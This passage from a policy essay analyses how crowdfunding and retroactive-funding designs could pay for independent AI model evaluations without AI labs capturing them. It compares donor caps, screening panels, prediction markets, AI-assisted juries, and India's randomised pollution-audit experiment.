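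| Rule | Demanding test's match | How a lab could get around it | Who else could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $9,070 | | |
| Leave lab employees out of the match | $100,000 | Recruit contractors, relatives or customers | Staff who know how models fail |
| Let one employer's staff move at most 5% of the pool | $95,000 | Have staff hide where they work | Nurses at a large hospital group |
| Let one project receive at most 60% of the pool | $40,000 | Spread donations over several mild tests | Costly tests with wide support |

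The simplest rule is to give no matching money for gifts from lab employees, though the gifts themselves would still reach the projects. The rule should cover every lab, because otherwise one lab's staff could draw matching money to tests of a rival. It should also cover people who left a lab recently, perhaps in the past 12 months, the period that California's new law uses for one of its limits on auditors. Ideally it would cover large shareholders too, though they would be harder for an operator to identify.

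A limit per employer is gentler than counting an employer's staff as one donor. The operator would recompute the match without each employer's staff, as in the earlier test for capture, and reduce the staff's influence until leaving them out shifted no more than 5% of the pool. The 400 nurses who lost their whole match under the one-donor rule could still direct $5,000. But if half of the lab's employees hid where they worked, the mild test would get about $76,000.

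Caps on projects are easier to enforce because the operator doesn't need to know anything about the donors. Gitcoin's October 2025 rounds capped projects but apparently not employers. But a lab can get around a project cap by spreading its support. If each of the 400 employees divided their $25 equally between three mild tests, each test would get $30,310, well below the 60% cap, and the demanding test would still get only $9,070. The three raw matches add up to exactly what one test would have received, so splitting the donations doesn't reduce the total. A project cap therefore limits how much one project can take, but gives little protection against a lab with several acceptable tests to choose from.

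### Sponsors, screeners and operators

Rules for donors don't prevent capture if a sponsor can exclude a demanding test before the round opens. According to Giveth, Gitcoin supplied the matching pool for the two October 2025 rounds that Giveth ran and helped define which projects could enter. That is reasonable for a sponsor that wants good software, but a lab that sponsors tests of its own models should have no say in eligibility. The operator should also receive the whole sum before it sees any proposals, so that the sponsor can't withdraw if it dislikes one.

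The contract could also require the lab to give every funded evaluator the same access to its models, so that the lab couldn't favour friendly evaluators. The main drawback is that some labs would refuse to sponsor a round on these terms.

Expert screening can remove badly designed tests before the crowd votes, but it gives the screeners a veto. Organisers have already had trouble with screening in ordinary rounds. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report on a Gitcoin funding programme discussed below, mentions a controversy over a Zuzalu round that had excluded genuine events.

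A screening panel would be harder to capture if screeners could reject a proposal only for poor methods or safety risks and had to give written reasons. The operator could also draw screeners at random for each proposal. Suppose a lab has influence over two of ten screeners. If those two sit on a fixed panel of three, the lab can win every majority vote. If the operator draws three of the ten at random each time, both will be on the panel for only one proposal in 15, on average.

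### Paying after the work is done

Retroactive funding pays for results, which would prevent an evaluator from winning support for a demanding test and then delivering an easy one. In the best-known programme, Optimism invites people called badgeholders to divide money between projects that have already proved useful. Because the organisers choose the voters, nobody can gain influence by opening more accounts.

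Badgeholders can still trade votes. Optimism used quadratic voting in its first round, where *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* finds the √2 gain mentioned earlier. If two voters with different favourite projects each split 100 tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50 = 14.1 votes instead of √100 = 10.

Optimism later tried averaging the amounts voters gave each project, and then tried versions of the median. If the average includes everyone who gave nothing, trading votes brings no gain. If it leaves them out, opponents can lower a project's average by giving it a tiny amount. A tiny vote can lower the median even more. Suppose four voters give a project 100 tokens and four give it almost none, so the median and the average are both about 50. One more tiny vote reduces the median to almost zero, but the average only to about 44.

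The study also ran 10,000 simulations of attacks on rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. It scored how much each attack changed the division of money, with zero meaning no change. When individual voters colluded, the score was below 0.02 for quadratic voting, 0.04 to 0.07 for the median and 0.4 to 0.5 for the average. When projects organised their supporters, quadratic voting scored about 0.25, while the median and the average scored more than 9,000.

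That gap probably exaggerates the advantage of quadratic voting. In the published formulas, voters outside the plot vote normally during attacks on quadratic voting, but in the other attacks everyone seems to follow the attackers' strategy. The study's recommendation to replace voters regularly is better supported, because people are less likely to trade votes if they don't expect to meet again. This would be difficult for AI evaluations, though, because there are few qualified judges. Secret votes would also discourage trading, because neither side could check that the other had kept the deal.

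Retroactive funding also comes after the work is done, but evaluators need money before they start. Those who can afford to wait may be the ones with support from labs or wealthy investors. A Gitcoin programme that began in October 2025 dealt with this by paying part of the money in advance. Gitcoin reports that 12 projects received $81,800 this way and that a nine-member council was to award a further $60,000 based on their results.

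The other problem is that the judges know how each test turned out. A lab embarrassed by a result would know which payment it wanted to stop. The operator could reduce this risk by having judges score the methods before seeing the results or the names of the models.

### Prediction markets with a human jury

Deep Funding, the programme mentioned above, was set up to divide $350,000 between 98 software projects. People, often using AI models, bet on how expert jurors would compare the projects, and the market prices set each project's share. A project with a 10% share would be allocated $35,000. If market prices also set its originality at 80%, it would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to the software it depends on.

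The designers argue that a project that bets on itself to push up its price will lose money when the jury disagrees, while honest traders profit. But one percentage point of the pool is worth $3,500, so a project that gained a point could still come out ahead if it lost less than that on its bets. The defence also relies on other traders noticing the manipulation and betting against it, and traders had placed only about $1,500 in bets when the organisers published their status report. Under another version of the design, *Deep Funding*, judges would examine projects whose prices showed signs of manipulation and could override the market.

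The jury is small as well. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors in an earlier trial. Agreement was 89% when the two projects were very different but 63% when they were similar, and jurors who took longer did no better. AI evaluations competing for the same money would often be similar.

A committee of three decides which of the jurors' comparisons count. The status report says this committee "holds significant power" and includes a request for advice on how to design it. Two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, and the third is one of the round's operators. The guild's projects were part of the trial, and the organisers carried 44 projects over from it without further checks. The operator on the committee also added their own software to the list of projects eligible for money. The organisers disclosed all this, and there is no sign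 of abuse. A round for AI evaluations should still bar operators from competing and keep anyone with a project in the round off the final committee.

### When a lab's model helps to judge

Deep Funding also raises a conflict that human panels don't have, because AI companies make the models that help the jurors. Allan Niemerg, who built the jury's software, describes how it worked in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Two OpenAI models helped write a summary of every project. Jurors also saw an AI system's opinion of which project was more valuable and by how much. When they weighted the software that a project depends on, they started from a table that AI had already filled in.

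Jurors liked this help, and it solved a real problem. Without it, they had typically called one project five times as valuable as another, although their answers taken together implied a ratio of only 1.8. But the pre-filled weights may also steer them. Maintainers might correct only four to seven entries in a long list in one session. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant named Anas explains that he based his forecasts mainly on the pre-filled weights because he expected most jurors to change only a few. If he was right, the contest partly rewards predicting the AI's suggestions.

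In a round for AI evaluations, an OpenAI model might summarise a proposal to test OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that these models favoured their maker, but a model can be biased without anyone intending it. When Niemerg tried to simulate jurors with AI, the simulated jurors tended to pick whichever option came first. An operator could test for such effects by giving some judges summaries from a different company's model and others no AI help, then comparing their decisions.

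Another Gitcoin experiment, a round for 50 environmental and community projects, gave AI scores a direct role in dividing money (Bryant and Aiyeloja, 2025, *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 each scored every project from 1 to 10 on five criteria. At least three people then reviewed each project, and the average of their scores determined half of its match. Donations determined the other half through CO-QF.

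Splitting the match this way limits what a crowd can capture. If the judges in the earlier example scored both tests equally, the demanding test would get $29,535 instead of $9,070. In the actual round, no project received as much as $4,000 of the $90,000 in matching funds, and the organisers worried that they had under-rewarded the best ones. They concluded that AI-assisted evaluation was ready for use because the two models had produced consistent, detailed reports. This shows that the reports were usable, but not that the scores were accurate. The organisers didn't compare the scores with an independent measure of quality, and the reviewers' agreement is weak evidence because they worked from the AI reports.

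*DeepGov Phase 3* describes a different arrangement from the same season, in which three AI agents with different political values each proposed how to divide money, and people voted on which agent should direct a $25,000 pool. Voters got extra credits in proportion to their past donations to Gitcoin, which would give an organised group of regular donors an advantage. Voters could at least read each agent's stated values, though a lab whose model ran all three agents would have some influence over every choice.

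### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence that payment rules change evaluators' behaviour comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors every year. The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and firms could lose their licence for false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, often less than proper measurements cost.

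Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 factories over two years and picked about half at random for new rules:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
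| Typical fee per audit | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Firms that audited factories under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest auditors. The factories responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

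Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expect the parts to depend on one another. A higher fee alone, for example, wouldn't stop a factory from paying a bribe on top. The old three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, so relying on rotation alone for AI evaluators would be unwise.

Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. The closest parallel is a lab that pays for an audit of its own models, as California's new laws allow. In a crowd-funded round, the lab already doesn't pay the evaluator, but the round could adopt the other parts of the system. Donors could choose which risk to test, and the operator could then pick a qualified evaluator at random, pay a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of the work. An evaluator would gain less by designing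 a proposal to please a lab.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 firms did much the same job in the first year. The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, and a group that specialises in biological risks can't easily replace one that studies manipulation. Labs would also have to give access to whichever evaluator the operator drew.

Repeating the work would suit some tests better than others. A second team can run a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model and expect similar scores. In open-ended red teaming, two honest teams may find different flaws, so paying evaluators to agree with a second team could discourage them from looking in unusual places. The factories also had a strong reason to respond, because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. Few labs face comparable penalties for a bad test result.

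Independent checks would also cost more. The fee in Gujarat was almost twice what factories usually paid, not counting the cost of repeating the readings. The 2026 investigation of OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, so repeating a fifth of it would have cost an outside team about $80,000.
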